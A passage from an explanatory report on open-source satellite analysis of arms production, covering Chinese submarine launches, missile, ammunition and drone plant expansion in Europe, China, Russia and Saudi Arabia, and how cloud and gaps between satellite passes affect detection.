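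Launches are better evidence. Khanna listed six launches of attack submarines from the new halls between May 2022 and July 2024, the last few about four months apart. From this he estimated three a year, rising to perhaps four. He added 1.5 to two ballistic-missile submarines a year, based on the second hall. But his list relies partly on an internet forum for military enthusiasts, and others have counted differently. The table compares estimates for the Type 093B, the improved attack submarine that Huludao has launched since 2022.

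| Source | Type 093B boats launched | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | 4 | May 2022 to January 2023 |
| Khanna | 6 | May 2022 to July 2024 |
| Naval News | 7 | 2022 to late 2025 |
| Rick Joe, an analyst quoted by Defense News | 7 to 9 | To February 2026 |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) | 9 | 2022 to February 2026 |

These counts are hard to reconcile. The Defense Department counts four launches by January 2023, while Khanna counts two. Khanna and Naval News can both be right only if the yard launched just one boat in the year or more after July 2024. Defense News converts Joe's estimate into three launches a year, but seven to nine boats since May 2022 is closer to two a year.

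Naval News' *Reviewing The Chinese Navy In 2025* gives seven as a reasonable estimate of the number of new submarines launched at Huludao. The outlet said the yard appeared capable of building significantly more. The count is uncertain because Naval News had little access to detailed satellite images and worked mostly from free ones with 10 m pixels, supplemented by talks with observers who had seen better. Almost no photographs taken from the ground exist. Gaps in the public images may have hidden some launches, which would make the count too low. But Huludao also brings older submarines into its new launch docks for repair, and an analyst who mistook one for a new boat would count too many.

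That mistake is easy to make with images this coarse. A Type 093B is about 110 m long and 11 m wide, so it covers only about 12 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, in a line roughly one pixel wide. An analyst can see that a submarine is in the dock but can hardly tell which type it is.

Images from early 2026 showed six of China's Type 094 ballistic-missile submarines at four yards and bases, according to Breaking Defense's *China's nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026). The IISS reasoned that others must have been on patrol or under cover for refitting, and concluded that China had "almost certainly" launched a seventh in 2024 and an eighth in 2025. Naval News found no newly built Type 094s in images from 2025 and kept its estimate at six in service. Six is a firm minimum, but the other two depend on how many boats were out of sight, so "almost certainly" looks too strong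 on the satellite evidence alone.

### The submarines of 2026

In February 2026 a new kind of attack submarine appeared in the launch dock at Huludao. In a Sentinel-2 image from February 9, it looked like another Type 093B, according to Naval News' *First Chinese Type 09V Nuclear Powered Attack Submarine Appears At Bohai* (2026). Sharper images showed a hull 12 to 13 m wide and X-shaped rudders, which no Chinese nuclear submarine had carried before. Naval News identified it as the first Type 095, a design analysts had expected for years.

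The extra width is a fraction of a Sentinel-2 pixel, but it makes the boat much larger because a hull's volume grows with the square of its width. Naval News estimated that the submarine would displace 9,000 to 10,000 tons submerged, against about 7,000 for the older type. But Rahmat (2026), in *China begins outfitting first Type 095 nuclear attack submarine*, measured it at 110 m by 12 m and judged it largely similar in size to the older boats. Ice and shadows partly hid the propulsion gear at the stern, so both sources had to infer the type of propulsion from the rest of the design.

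A bigger surprise followed at Jiangnan, which had never built a nuclear-powered submarine. According to Dominguez (2026), *Is China building a new type of attack submarine?*, a BlackSky satellite photographed a submarine about 120 m long on a floating dock there on May 29. It had almost no sail, the tower on top of a submarine that holds its periscopes and masts. China had not announced the submarine. Naval News' *New Mystery Submarine Signals China's Rapid Undersea Expansion* called the type previously unreported and unexpected, although analysts had been studying images of Jiangnan for years. A submarine of that size normally takes years to build, so most of the work presumably went unseen. Jiangnan has a hall where crews assemble large sections of warships indoors.

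Analysts still do not know what powers the sail-less submarine at Jiangnan shipyard. According to Naval News, a normal nuclear reactor is most likely, since the boat would otherwise be by far the largest conventionally powered submarine in the world. A Western specialist told Dominguez that the question was open. Analysts could see the compartments inside an unfinished hull at Dalian, but this submarine's hull was already closed when it came into view. Rahmat (2026), in *China begins outfitting 'sail-less' submarine at Jiangnan shipyard*, could not confirm even the arrangement of its rudders from above.

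Another submarine seems to have left the halls at Huludao at about the same time. Naval News relayed speculation that it was the same type as the Jiangnan boat. *New Large Chinese Submarine With Very Unique Feature* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that it had an ordinary sail and might be a second Type 095. In September, *Chinese Next-Generation Submarine Developments Spotted In New Satellite Imagery* (Newdick and Trevithick, 2026) described a next-generation boat taking shape at the yard. By then it was no longer clear which design was the Type 095. Naval News had given that name to the February boat because it matched expectations, but reopened the question when the Jiangnan submarine turned out to be about the same size.

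## How is the growth of missile and ammunition plants measured from orbit?

Analysts measure the growth of missile and ammunition plants by how much ground the builders have disturbed, how much roof they have added and what kinds of building have gone up. They can count new warships directly because the ships spend months at an open quay, but satellites seldom photograph shells, missiles and drones, which usually leave the factory in crates. It is much harder to work out from measurements of a plant how many weapons it makes.

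### Radar images of Europe's plants

In August 2025 the Financial Times published a survey of 150 European sites linked to ammunition and missile production, belonging to 37 companies. Its reporters used data from more than 1,000 passes by ESA's Sentinel-1 radar satellites. The area of changed ground at the sites rose from 790,000 square metres in 2020–21 to 2.8 million in 2024–25, according to Euromaidan Press' *FT: European defense plant space tripled since 2021*. The survey found more than 7 million square metres of new development in total, and signs of expansion at about a third of the sites.

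Radar suits this kind of survey because clouds do not interrupt the series of images, and a satellite on the same track views a site from the same angle each time, so a computer can compare the images pixel by pixel. Two tools that map war damage with Sentinel-1 show how such a comparison works, though the Financial Times may have used a different method. SERTIT, a mapping service at the University of Strasbourg, compares at least three radar images from before an event with one from afterwards. The investigative group Bellingcat uses a full year of earlier images to measure how much each pixel normally varies, according to MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through*. Its program then marks the pixels whose change is larger than 99% of their normal variations.

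The radar echo from a field varies within limits as rain and crops change. When builders strip the soil, pour concrete and put up steel, the echo moves outside those limits and stays there. Analysts can outline the clusters of changed pixels and add up their area. Each Sentinel-1 pixel covers 100 square metres, so 2.8 million square metres is about 28,000 pixels. The Financial Times found changes over 94,000 square metres, or about 940 pixels, since 2022 at the missile-maker MBDA's German headquarters in Schrobenhausen.

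With a 99% threshold, about 100 pixels would appear changed by chance at a plant covering one square kilometre, even if nobody had built anything. That amounts to 10,000 square metres of false construction. Most of these pixels are easy to discard because they are scattered, whereas real building work changes pixels in clusters. B92's *Goodbye to peace* (2025) reports that the Financial Times also checked each site against optical images.

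Even an accurate map of changed ground includes roads, car parks and cleared land as well as factories. The survey covered 88 sites linked to a €500 million European Union programme for ammunition production. Twenty had clearly expanded, some with new factories, but at another 14 the changes were small, such as a new car park. Radar can also miss growth. Mezha's *Europe triples defense factory expansion* notes that BAE Systems reused an existing building at a plant in northern England, so the satellites may have recorded no change there.

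The figures of 790,000 and 2.8 million square metres are for ground that changed during each period, not for the total size of the plants. Building work was therefore going on about three and a half times as fast, but the plants themselves grew by a smaller proportion, so the headline that plant space had tripled is a misreading. Depending on how the analyst sets the baseline, the same plot could count twice, once when crews clear it and again when they put up a building.

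### China's missile plants

CNN's November 2025 analysis, *‘A new arms race’*, measured buildings rather than changed ground at 136 Chinese sites, 99 linked to missile manufacturing and 37 that were Rocket Force bases. Since early 2020, 65 of the manufacturing sites and 22 of the bases had expanded, or 64% of the total. Together they had gained more than 21 million square feet (about 2 million square metres) of floor space. The rate of expansion at the production sites nearly doubled in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

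The reporters drew up the list of sites mostly from documents. They first looked up the subsidiaries of China's two big state-owned missile and space conglomerates, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation. They then searched government notices for building projects. One notice mentioned a project in Shaanxi province belonging to an academy that is the main contractor for solid-fuel rockets. Others gave the project's size and rough location. The reporters used those details to find the exact site in satellite images, which already showed blast walls under construction. The full list includes more than a dozen sites that nobody had publicly reported.

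CNN measured how much floor space each site added in each year since 2020. One Beijing site that helps produce the DF-26, a missile that can reach the American base on Guam, grew by nearly 50%. A plant belonging to the Nanjing Chenguang Group grew by more than 27%, according to Militarnyi's *CNN*.

This method depends heavily on the notices. A test site in the mountains of Sanyuan county, near Xi'an, looks unremarkable from above, and CNN linked it to missile work through a notice naming the organisations involved. A similar-looking plant with no such notice would be missing from the list. The list also includes research and testing centres, so some of the 2 million square metres is not used to make missiles. Experts told CNN that the extra space could lead to "exponential" growth in output. That is possible at some plants, but floor space alone is no reason to expect it.

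### Why explosives plants are easy to recognise

Plants that make explosives or rocket propellant spread their buildings out more than most factories do, so that an accident in one building does not set off the next. The dangerous stages take place in small, isolated sheds, many of them surrounded by banks of earth, called berms or revetments, which stop fragments and deflect a blast upwards. In satellite images, small buildings are scattered across large clearings and joined by long roads and pipes, and many have their own ring of earth. An owner who left out the gaps and banks to disguise the plant could lose all of it in one accident.

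American photo interpreters were using these features in the 1960s. *Solid Propellant Rocket Motor Test Facilities and Probable Solid Propellant Production Facilities*, a declassified CIA report from that decade, compares six Soviet sites. The interpreters first noticed the test stands, where engineers fire a motor horizontally towards a sloping blast deflector. They only later connected the stands with buildings under construction inside the explosives plants next door.

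At five of the six sites, the interpreters found possible casting buildings, where workers pour propellant into rocket motors. Each was a large unprotected building joined to one or more heavily banked ones. The interpreters suggested that crews brought the ingredients together in the unprotected building and cast the motor in a banked one, but they did not clearly understand how the buildings worked. The sixth site, Kemerovo, had no such building, and the interpreters could not confirm the site's purpose.

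Those old reports still help analysts decide where to look. Fabian Hinz of the IISS, a London research institute, used declassified CIA documents and Russian press reports to list where the Soviet Union had made solid-fuel motors. Maxar images from July to October 2024 showed cleared vegetation and extensive new construction at five of these sites, according to Reuters' *Satellite photos show Russia plans to expand missile production, researcher says* (2024). Three of the five are at Biysk, Perm and Kamensk-Shakhtinsky, which all appear in the 1960s report.

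A plant's layout shows the kind of work done there but not the specific product. Hinz said the images did not show which motors Russia planned to make more of, and Russia builds solid-fuel rockets ranging from small battlefield types to intercontinental missiles. Several plants may also contribute to a single missile, according to the Military Balance Blog's *Russia is expanding its solid-propellant motor-production facilities* (2024). Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian forces, told Reuters he saw no explanation for the construction except increased missile production.

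### New casting pits at al-Duwadimi

Analysts can learn a lot from images of a building taken before its roof goes on, as they did with a smaller plant near al-Duwadimi, Saudi Arabia, about 200 km west of Riyadh. Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the James Martin Center identified the plant in late 2018. *Satellite Imagery Suggests Saudi Arabia Is Building Ballistic Missile Factory* (Chin, 2019) reports that Michael Ellman, a missile expert at IISS, thought it closely resembled a plant at Lantian in China.

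For nearly three years, the images did not show clearly whether the Saudi plant was working. Between October 26 and November 2, 2021, someone burned waste in a pit at the site. Casting a solid-fuel motor leaves surplus propellant, which plants often burn because it is dangerous to keep. Lewis (2021), in *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles*, took the fire as the first unambiguous evidence of production. Three sources then told CNN that a classified American assessment had reached the same conclusion.

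In October 2026, Sam Lair and Michael Duitsman of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reported two new buildings at the plant (*Saudi Arabia Expands Missile Production at al-Duwadimi*, Lair and Duitsman, 2026). One is probably for casting motors and the other for storing ingredients or finished parts. Crews began clearing ground in April 2025 but made little progress until the autumn, when they poured concrete and dug a trench from the casting building to a bunker that may hold its control room.

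To make a solid-fuel motor, workers mix dry ingredients with a liquid binder and pour the mixture into a casing that stands in a pit, where it hardens, usually at a raised temperature. The width of the pit therefore limits the width of the missile. Planet images from December 2025 showed pits 5 to 6 m on each side. Such a pit is 10 to 12 pixels wide at a resolution of 50 cm, but about two at 3 m. By September 18, 2026, the building was nearly complete, with most of its roof in place, and crews were installing heavy blast walls on its north and south sides. The walls resemble those at Bacchus West, an American rocket plant in Utah, and at an explosives or propellant plant at Parchin in Iran.

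The pits and walls are strong evidence that the building is for casting. The evidence for larger missiles is weaker, and is mainly that the building is bigger than any other possible casting building at the plant. A pit 5 m wide is wider than any ballistic missile in service, so it sets only a loose upper limit on missile diameter. Lair and Duitsman acknowledge that crews might instead cast several smaller motors in one pit, in which case the plant would make more missiles but not larger ones. They are also less sure about the storage building, which stands apart from the production area and has poles around it that look like lightning protection. These features suggest that it will hold something explosive.

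In mid-October 2026, wreckage of a Chinese-made DF-15A missile appeared in Yemen, the first sign that Saudi Arabia had fired any of the missiles it had spent decades importing. This prompted the two researchers to check the known Saudi missile sites, where they noticed the construction about a year and a half after it began. By then a roof mostly covered the pits, but Planet's archive still had the pictures from December.

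### The drone plant at Alabuga

Russia's largest known drone plant has few of these features, because assembling drones needs little more than large sheds. The plant, in the Alabuga special economic zone near Yelabuga, Tatarstan, makes the Geran-2, a Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of its growth. The complex grew from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116 in early 2026, including 67 finished housing blocks with room for about 20,000 workers.

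The first two buildings cover 38,000 square metres each. Work on them had begun by March 2021, before Russia had any agreement with Iran to make drones, so no one could have told from the construction what they would eventually be used for. CSIS gives dates and areas for most of the large production buildings and warehouses that followed. Adding up the areas gives about 115,000 square metres in April 2023, 252,000 in October 2024 and 323,000 in February 2026.

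CSIS linked two new buildings to the drone plant because crews built covered walkways to them from the original factory in October 2024 and extended the factory's security wall around both in February 2025. Metal netting to stop Ukrainian drones appeared over the original roofs in mid-2023 and, apparently, over a neighbouring building in November 2025. Also in 2025, crews built a concrete store of about 36 by 23 m and covered it with earth. CSIS thinks it may hold warheads, since it was then the only store of its kind in the area.

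Other images gave clues to activity inside the factory. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory* reports that one winter there was less snow on the roofs of the two main buildings than on nearby roofs. The difference suggests the two buildings were heated, but it doesn't show how many drones were being made there.

The plant has kept growing. The zone gained 340 hectares between May 2025 and May 2026, according to a Radio Liberty analysis cited in Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026). That is 3.4 million square metres, more than the whole area CSIS gives for the drone complex, so the two figures are evidently based on different boundaries. The table lists both with the European and Chinese totals.

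| Source | Place | What the area covers | Area (million square metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, in Euromaidan Press | 150 European sites | Ground with new development, including roads and clearing | More than 7 |
| CNN | 136 Chinese sites | Floor space of new buildings | About 2 |
| CSIS | Alabuga drone complex | The complex as a whole | 2.8 |
| Radio Liberty, in Kyiv Post | Alabuga economic zone | Land added in one year | 3.4 |

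These figures use different measures, so they can't be compared fairly. Comparing them directly would make it seem that Europe had expanded more than three times as much as China, and that one Russian industrial zone had outgrown China's whole missile industry in a year. The floor space of new buildings is probably the most useful common measure.

### From floor area to weapons

At Alabuga, drone output appears to have grown much faster than floor area, so analysts could not reliably estimate one from the other. Ukrainska Pravda's *OSINT Report* (2025) cites an IISS finding that the production area had doubled since 2023, which fits the CSIS dates. Ukraine's military intelligence estimates that Russia's output of long-range drones rose fivefold from its August 2024 level, to more than 5,000 a month, of which 2,700 were real attack drones and the rest decoys. Even if Russia made no decoys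 in August 2024, its output of attack drones grew about 2.7 times. The large buildings at Alabuga grew by only about a third between that August and the following spring.

The comparison is rough because the drone figures cover all of Russia and come from a country at war with it. Also, by CSIS's dates, three of the large buildings at Alabuga went into operation nine to twelve months after their exteriors were finished, so some of the later growth in output came from older construction.

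A plant can increase output without new construction by adding shifts. Going from one shift a day to three can raise output up to threefold. The Omsk tank plant works around the clock, refitting old T-80 tanks. The Economist's *A glimpse inside Putin’s secret arms empire* (2025) tracked activity there by counting mobile phones and other devices, and found a sharp rise since the invasion. The data included only 2% to 10% of the devices present, so they could show a trend but not the size of the workforce. In Biysk, a centre of explosives production, the time people stayed in one place rose by 32% during second- and third-shift hours.

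New buildings also need workers and machines. Hinz told Reuters that Russia had a labour shortage across its economy and might struggle to get advanced machine tools because of Western sanctions. The dormitories at Alabuga are useful evidence of staffing, since an operator that houses thousands of extra workers probably intends to use them. But images do not show how full a building is, as with the submarine halls at Huludao, and an analyst who assumes the usual density of machines could guess too high or too low. BAE Systems expects a new explosives-filling building at Glascoed in Wales to raise its capacity for 155 mm shells sixteenfold, according to Euromaidan Press. Satellite images showed the digging there, but an analyst could not have worked out that figure from them.

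A shortage of one ingredient can limit production at many plants. Modern solid propellant is mostly ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen to burn the fuel, and the Military Balance Blog reports that Russia relies on a single producer. That producer announced a renovation of its plant in 2022, but satellite images had shown no significant change by November 2024, even though five rocket motor plants were expanding. Russia may be importing the chemical, or the renovation may have put new equipment in old buildings. Otherwise, the motor plants could run short of propellant. Artillery production is also vulnerable to shortages because Russia still imports chromite for gun barrels and cotton cellulose for propellant, according to The Economist.

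The same uncertainty applies to a single new production line, even one that could greatly increase output. Reuters estimated that a line under construction at the Biysk Oleum Plant could make 6,000 tonnes a year of the explosive RDX, enough to fill about 1.28 million artillery shells. Ukraine's military intelligence estimated that Russia made about 2 million shells of the main artillery calibres in 2024. The Moscow Times' *Siberian Arms Plant Expanding to Produce High-Powered Explosives* (2025) reports that the line was due for completion in late 2025, but that a source called that date unrealistic and the project slipped. The reporters relied on procurement records and people close to the project. An analyst with only images could have followed the construction but would have had little basis for estimating the tonnage.

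Governments and companies often quote capacity, which is what a plant could make if it had everything it needed. Clapp (2026), in *European defence industry*, puts the European Union's ammunition capacity at about 300,000 rounds a year in 2022 and an estimated 2 million by the end of 2025. Officials and people in the industry told the Financial Times that actual output was probably well below capacity.

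### Comparing forecasts with later figures

The three main studies measured construction but did not forecast weapons output, so they offer no forecast to check. The Russian rocket-motor plants offer a partial test. In November 2024 Hinz concluded from the images that Russia was preparing to make many more solid-fuel motors. Internal documents later put Russia's solid rocket fuel production at 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes in 2023 and 5,000 to 8,500 tonnes in 2025, according to Moiseienko's *Russia Plans Massive Rocket Fuel Surge for Its War* in the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

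If those documents are genuine, Hinz was right that output increased. It grew between 2.5 and 8.5 times, a range so wide that almost any estimate based on floor area would have fallen inside it. Older production lines probably made some of the extra fuel, since construction was still under way at the five complexes in autumn 2024.

The best-known failure to estimate a rival's arms production came before satellites. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. American analysts assumed that up to 40 were in service and that a rapid build-up was under way, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. They significantly overestimated production until the end of 1957. New sources, including photographs from U-2 spy planes, helped correct the figures.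 The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total.

For Alabuga, the number of drones launched at Ukraine is a better check on production than floor area, because Russia fires the drones soon after making them. Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Imagery Update*, used satellite images to follow the plant's construction, but their institute has based other analyses of the site on launch counts. Analysts would have no such count for a country that stored its missiles instead of firing them.

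## Can cloud or gaps between passes hide a building site?

Cloud and gaps between satellite passes can hide work that lasts a few days or weeks. They are very unlikely to hide a finished building for long, because it will still be there on the next clear day. The wait for a clear image depends on how often satellites pass, how often the sky is clear and how long cloudy spells last.

### The chance of a clear view

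If every pass has the same chance, p, of a clear view, regardless of the weather on the previous pass, the chance that none of n passes gets a clear view is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one pass a day and p = 0.3, the chance of ten days without a clear view is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With p = 0.1, it is about 35% for ten days and about 4% for 30 days.

The Sentinel-2 pair passes over a site every five days, or six times in 30 days. If each pass has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1), all six fail about half the time. A 122-day building project gets 24 passes, and all of them fail about 8% of the time. With daily passes, the chance of missing the project for all 122 days would be less than one in 300,000.

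Even Planet's "daily" images are typically taken slightly more than a day apart. *A global analysis of the temporal availability of PlanetScope* (Roy, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examined all 175.8 million publicly available images taken by Planet's Dove satellites over 12 months. At the median location, the average time between images was 30.3 hours, or about 24 passes in 30 days. If each pass has a 10% chance of being clear, the chance of getting no clear image in a month is 8%, compared with 4% for 30 daily passes.

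Planners can estimate p, the share of passes with a clear view, by counting how often an earlier satellite had one. Mercury (2011) did this for HyspIRI, a satellite NASA was considering, using seven years of data from an older satellite that passed over at the same time of day. Multiplying p by the number of passes gives the expected number of clear views.

The software that picks out clear images can mistake pale, bare ground for cloud. Mercury's maps wrongly showed constant cloud over Saharan sand and freshly cleared parts of the Amazon. A newly cleared building plot is also pale and bare, so an automatic filter might discard some of the images that show it best. A person looking at the same images would probably not make that mistake.

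### Cloudy days come in runs

The formula overstates the chance of a clear view from daily passes because it treats each day's weather as independent. A day is more likely to be cloudy if the day before was, and some places have cloudy seasons that last for months.

Cloud also interrupts astronomers' observations. *Prospects of long-time-series observations from Dome C for transit search* (2008), which assesses an Antarctic site for finding planets around other stars, uses a simple model of alternating clear and cloudy spells. If the sky is clear for a share p of the time, the average cloudy spell is (1 − p)/p times as long as the average clear one. In the model, individual spells vary around those averages, and very short ones are rare.

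If clear spells last three days on average, the average cloudy spell lasts seven days at p = 0.3 and 27 days at p = 0.1. The table compares the chance of getting no clear view under the simple formula and under this model.

| Passes | p | Period | Simple formula | Cloud in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.3 | 10 days | 3% | 14% |
| Daily | 0.1 | 10 days | 35% | 63% |
| Daily | 0.1 | 30 days | 4% | 24% |
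| Daily | 0.1 | 122 days | 0.0003% | 0.2% |
| Every 5 days | 0.1 | 30 days | 53% | 52% |
| Every 5 days | 0.1 | 122 days | 8% | 7% |

The three-day figure is only an assumption, and shorter clear spells would bring the last two columns closer together. Runs of cloud greatly reduce the benefit of daily passes, because the same cloud is often still there the next day. They make almost no difference to passes five days apart, because the weather has time to change in between. Daily passes are still much better over any period longer than a few days.

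The model leaves out seasons, but measurements from the tropics suggest that they can make the waits much longer. Flores-Anderson, Cardille and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial and Temporal Availability of Cloud-free Optical Observations in the Tropics*, combined all the free images from Sentinel-2 and two American Landsat satellites for 2017 to 2021. In 2021 a typical spot had 49 clear views, and a quarter of spots had about 32 or fewer. If 32 clear views fell at random through the year, the longest gap between them would be about 45 days. But the study's figures for the wait in areas of rapid deforestation are about 100 days in Asia and 120 in Oceania.

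Flores-Anderson and colleagues call these average waiting times, but the underlying dataset records the longest wait in each year, so the figures are probably averages of the longest gaps. Those areas may also have had fewer than 32 clear views. Even so, a 100-day gap would cover most of a very fast construction project.

Outside the tropics the waits are usually shorter. Sudmanns, Tiede and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing global Sentinel-2 coverage dynamics and data availability for operational Earth observation*, found that the average time between cloud-free scenes in 2017 was less than two weeks in much of Africa and the Near East, and two to six weeks in Asia and Europe. Almost all of those scenes came from one satellite, which passed every ten days, and a second has since roughly doubled the number of passes. The study also counted a scene, a square 100 km across, as cloudy if cloud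 covered more than 10% of it. Many of the rejected scenes would still have shown a given building site clearly, so the wait for one site is shorter than these figures suggest.

### From the Gobi to Sichuan

Optical satellites can photograph some parts of China more easily than others. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud vertical structure across China from a national Ka-band cloud radar network*, used 80 upward-looking radars to measure cloud throughout 2024. Cloud was overhead 56.7% of the time on average, ranging from 40% to 70% by region. The highest figures were over the Sichuan Basin, a lowland ringed by mountains in the south-west, and the nearby edge of the Tibetan Plateau.

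The Gobi and the deserts beside it, where China built its silo fields, are among the less cloudy parts of the country. In *Fifteen-year statistical analysis of cloud characteristics over China*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2019) found from satellite data that the north-west has little cloud and the south has a lot. Some radar stations in the north-west recorded more cloud than those in the south-east, but much of it was thin, and a satellite can often see the ground through thin cloud.

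A reasonable guess for the desert is p = 0.5, meaning that cloud blocks half of all passes. By the simple formula, cloud would then block ten daily passes in a row about once in 1,000 tries, and would block every Sentinel-2 pass in a month less than 2% of the time. Cloud was therefore unlikely to hide the silo fields for long.

In Sichuan the annual average suggests p = 0.3, which gives about a 12% chance that every Sentinel-2 pass in a month fails. Visibility is worse in winter. Brockmann Consult's *Sichuan Basin in Winter* describes frequent fog, haze and low cloud, and says that Chongqing, a huge city in the region, has thick fog on about 70 days a year. In a bad winter month p could plausibly fall to 0.1, so a builder in the basin could hope to work for several weeks without appearing in a clear optical image.

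The time of day also affects p. According to Xu and colleagues, low winter cloud over China is most common around sunrise, and summer cloud at altitudes of about 3 to 9 km peaks in the late afternoon and early evening. Sentinel-2 crosses at about 10:30 a.m., as do most of Planet's Doves. Sudmanns and colleagues explain that mission planners chose that time for Sentinel-2 partly to avoid cloud. A satellite that passed only at dawn would get fewer clear views of Sichuan in winter.

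Even there, satellites have recorded long projects despite the cloud. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that satellite images show China expanding and upgrading several nuclear sites in Sichuan's valleys, including Zitong and Pingtong. Analysts traced the new investment back to about 2019. The government first built the sites under Mao Zedong, in remote valleys that would protect its weapons work from attack. The terrain and cloud may have prevented many individual pictures, but over several years there were enough clear days to show what had changed.

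### How long building takes

Large building projects take longer than most cloudy spells, even when the builders rush. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built the first phase of its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. Tesla broke ground for its Shanghai car factory on January 7, 2019, and handed over the first cars on December 30 that year. The data centre at Ajman is closer to the ordinary pace for a large building. Its roof was still unfinished a year and a half after the first fenced yards appeared.

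Temporary structures go up much faster. Crews can put up or take down an inflatable shelter over a missile silo in a couple of days, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The table gives the chance that optical satellites would get no clear view during each of these periods, using the simple formula for a very cloudy place (p = 0.1).

| Project | Time | Passes every 5 days | Daily passes |
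|---|---|---|---|
| Putting up a silo shelter | 2 days | 96% | 81% |
| Colossus, first phase | 122 days | 8% | 0.0003% |
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 51 weeks | 0.06% | Practically zero |
| Ajman data centre, to near-complete roof | 18 months | 0.001% | Practically zero |

xAI built Colossus in 122 days partly because it used an empty factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. xAI didn't have to clear a field or raise a steel frame, so satellite images would mostly have shown power and cooling equipment arriving outside.

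At p = 0.1, a builder would have to finish within about 33 days to have an even chance of going unseen if satellites passed every five days, or within about a week if they passed daily. A large factory takes longer than that to build. The odds in the table also cover only the construction period, and the finished building can still be seen on later passes. With daily passes at p = 0.1, the chance of a clear view reaches 90% within 22 days of completion by the simple formula, or within about 47 days if cloud comes in runs as described above.

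### What a missed month can hide

With lucky weather, a builder can still conceal valuable evidence that is visible only briefly. A lorry may unload and leave within an hour, machinery may stand beside a building for a few days before crews move it inside, and a hole may be open for a few weeks before a roof covers it.

If a construction stage lasts two weeks in a place where p = 0.1, the simple formula gives a 23% chance that daily passes will miss it altogether, and the model with runs of cloud gives about 53%. A pass every five days would allow only two or three chances to see it. An analyst can still photograph a roof after it is finished, but may never get to see an open pit if the passes miss that stage.

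The open silo shaft at Jilantai and the casting pits at al-Duwadimi were both in deserts, where clear days are common. A shed covered the Jilantai shaft within weeks. If the site had been as cloudy as Sichuan in winter, satellites could easily have missed the open shaft, and the first clear picture would have shown an ordinary-looking shed. The pits at al-Duwadimi were visible for longer, so cloud would probably have delayed a picture of them but not prevented it.

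Identifying equipment takes a more detailed image than the daily 3 m ones, and that image must also be taken on a clear day. If the machines are outside for only a week, clear daily images at 3 m may not help much in identifying them.

Gaps matter far less for finding the building itself, because software and people can piece together a sequence from the clear pictures available. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) describes a program by the satellite company BlackSky that looks for heavy construction in images from several kinds of satellite. The program first removes very cloudy images, then examines groups of ten from the beginning, middle and end of a period. In examples from Jacksonville, Florida, and Christchurch, New Zealand, it outlines sites from land clearing onwards. BlackSky has published example pictures but no error rates, so it is hard to say how often the program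 misses a site. The examples do show that satellites can record a project without photographing every stage.

### Seeing through the cloud

Weather has little effect on radar. The chance of a usable picture is close to 100% on every pass, so the wait for an image depends only on the gap between passes. Miller and colleagues list a pass every six days for the two Sentinel-1 satellites. At that rate, a 122-day project would appear in about 20 radar images even if the sky never cleared, and an analyst could date the first large disturbance of the ground to within about a week.

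Radar images are harder to read than optical ones because a stack of steel, a lorry and a generator can all look like bright dots. A casting pit 5 m wide would be narrower than one of Sentinel-1's 10 m pixels.

Radar satellites send their pulses down at an angle, so in Sichuan's mountains a steep ridge can also block them and leave part of the valley behind it black in the image. A satellite on a different track can often fill in some of the missing ground from the other side. The problem hardly matters on the flat floor of the basin.

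In cloudy places, analysts can get the most from radar and optical images by using them together. Radar shows that something large has changed, where it is and roughly when the work began. An optical satellite can then photograph the site on the next clear day to help show what it is. At p = 0.1 with daily passes, the simple formula gives an average wait of ten days, which is long for tracking a convoy but short compared with the time it takes to build a factory. Flores-Anderson and colleagues recommend radar for the same purpose in monitoring deforestation, but note that it is hard to work into existing systems.

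### Working between passes

A builder can also hide activity by scheduling it for when no satellite is overhead, because satellites follow predictable orbits. The best-known example is India's preparation for its 1998 nuclear tests.

In 1995 American spy satellites photographed preparations at the Pokhran test range, in the desert of Rajasthan. The United States confronted India with the evidence, and India did not go ahead. Three years later the engineers were more careful. According to later Indian accounts, they worked mostly at night and put their heavy machines back in the same places before morning, so that pictures from successive days would look alike. They also covered cables and hid the shafts under nets. India exploded five devices on May 11 and 13, 1998, and the United States had no warning.

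Timing was only part of the reason. An American inquiry afterwards also blamed analysts' assumption that India's new government would not risk a test. The army had dug the deepest shafts in the early 1980s, so the engineers had relatively little to hide. They needed to conceal people, vehicles and cables at an existing site for a few weeks.

Some satellites still pass at predictable times. Roy and colleagues found that the most common crossing times for the three generations of Planet's Dove satellites were 10:03, 10:16 and 10:29 a.m. local time. For each generation, 90% of images fell within a window of 1.5 to 2.25 hours. A crew working round the clock could stop visible deliveries for two hours each morning and lose about 8% of its time. This would avoid most of Planet's routine images, but the remaining 10% would give roughly ten chances to catch a delivery over 122 days.

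Other satellites make such a schedule harder to keep. McVicar and colleagues say that BlackSky's satellites can photograph a place up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk, or about once every 48 minutes over a 12-hour day. Radar satellites can also take images at night, when the Pokhran engineers did most of their work. But someone has to order these images, so a builder whose site nobody suspects may need to avoid only the routine morning passes. Once analysts are watching the site, the builder has to assume that a satellite could be overhead at almost any hour.

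Scheduling work around satellite passes does not hide a building. The Pokhran crews could return a bulldozer to its parking place before dawn, but a construction crew cannot restore a field after pouring a foundation on it. A steel frame that goes up overnight is still there when the satellites cross at about 10:15 the next morning. A crew could cover the work with a tent or a dome, but the cover would also appear in the image, as it did at Yumen.

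## How long does a new site go unnoticed?

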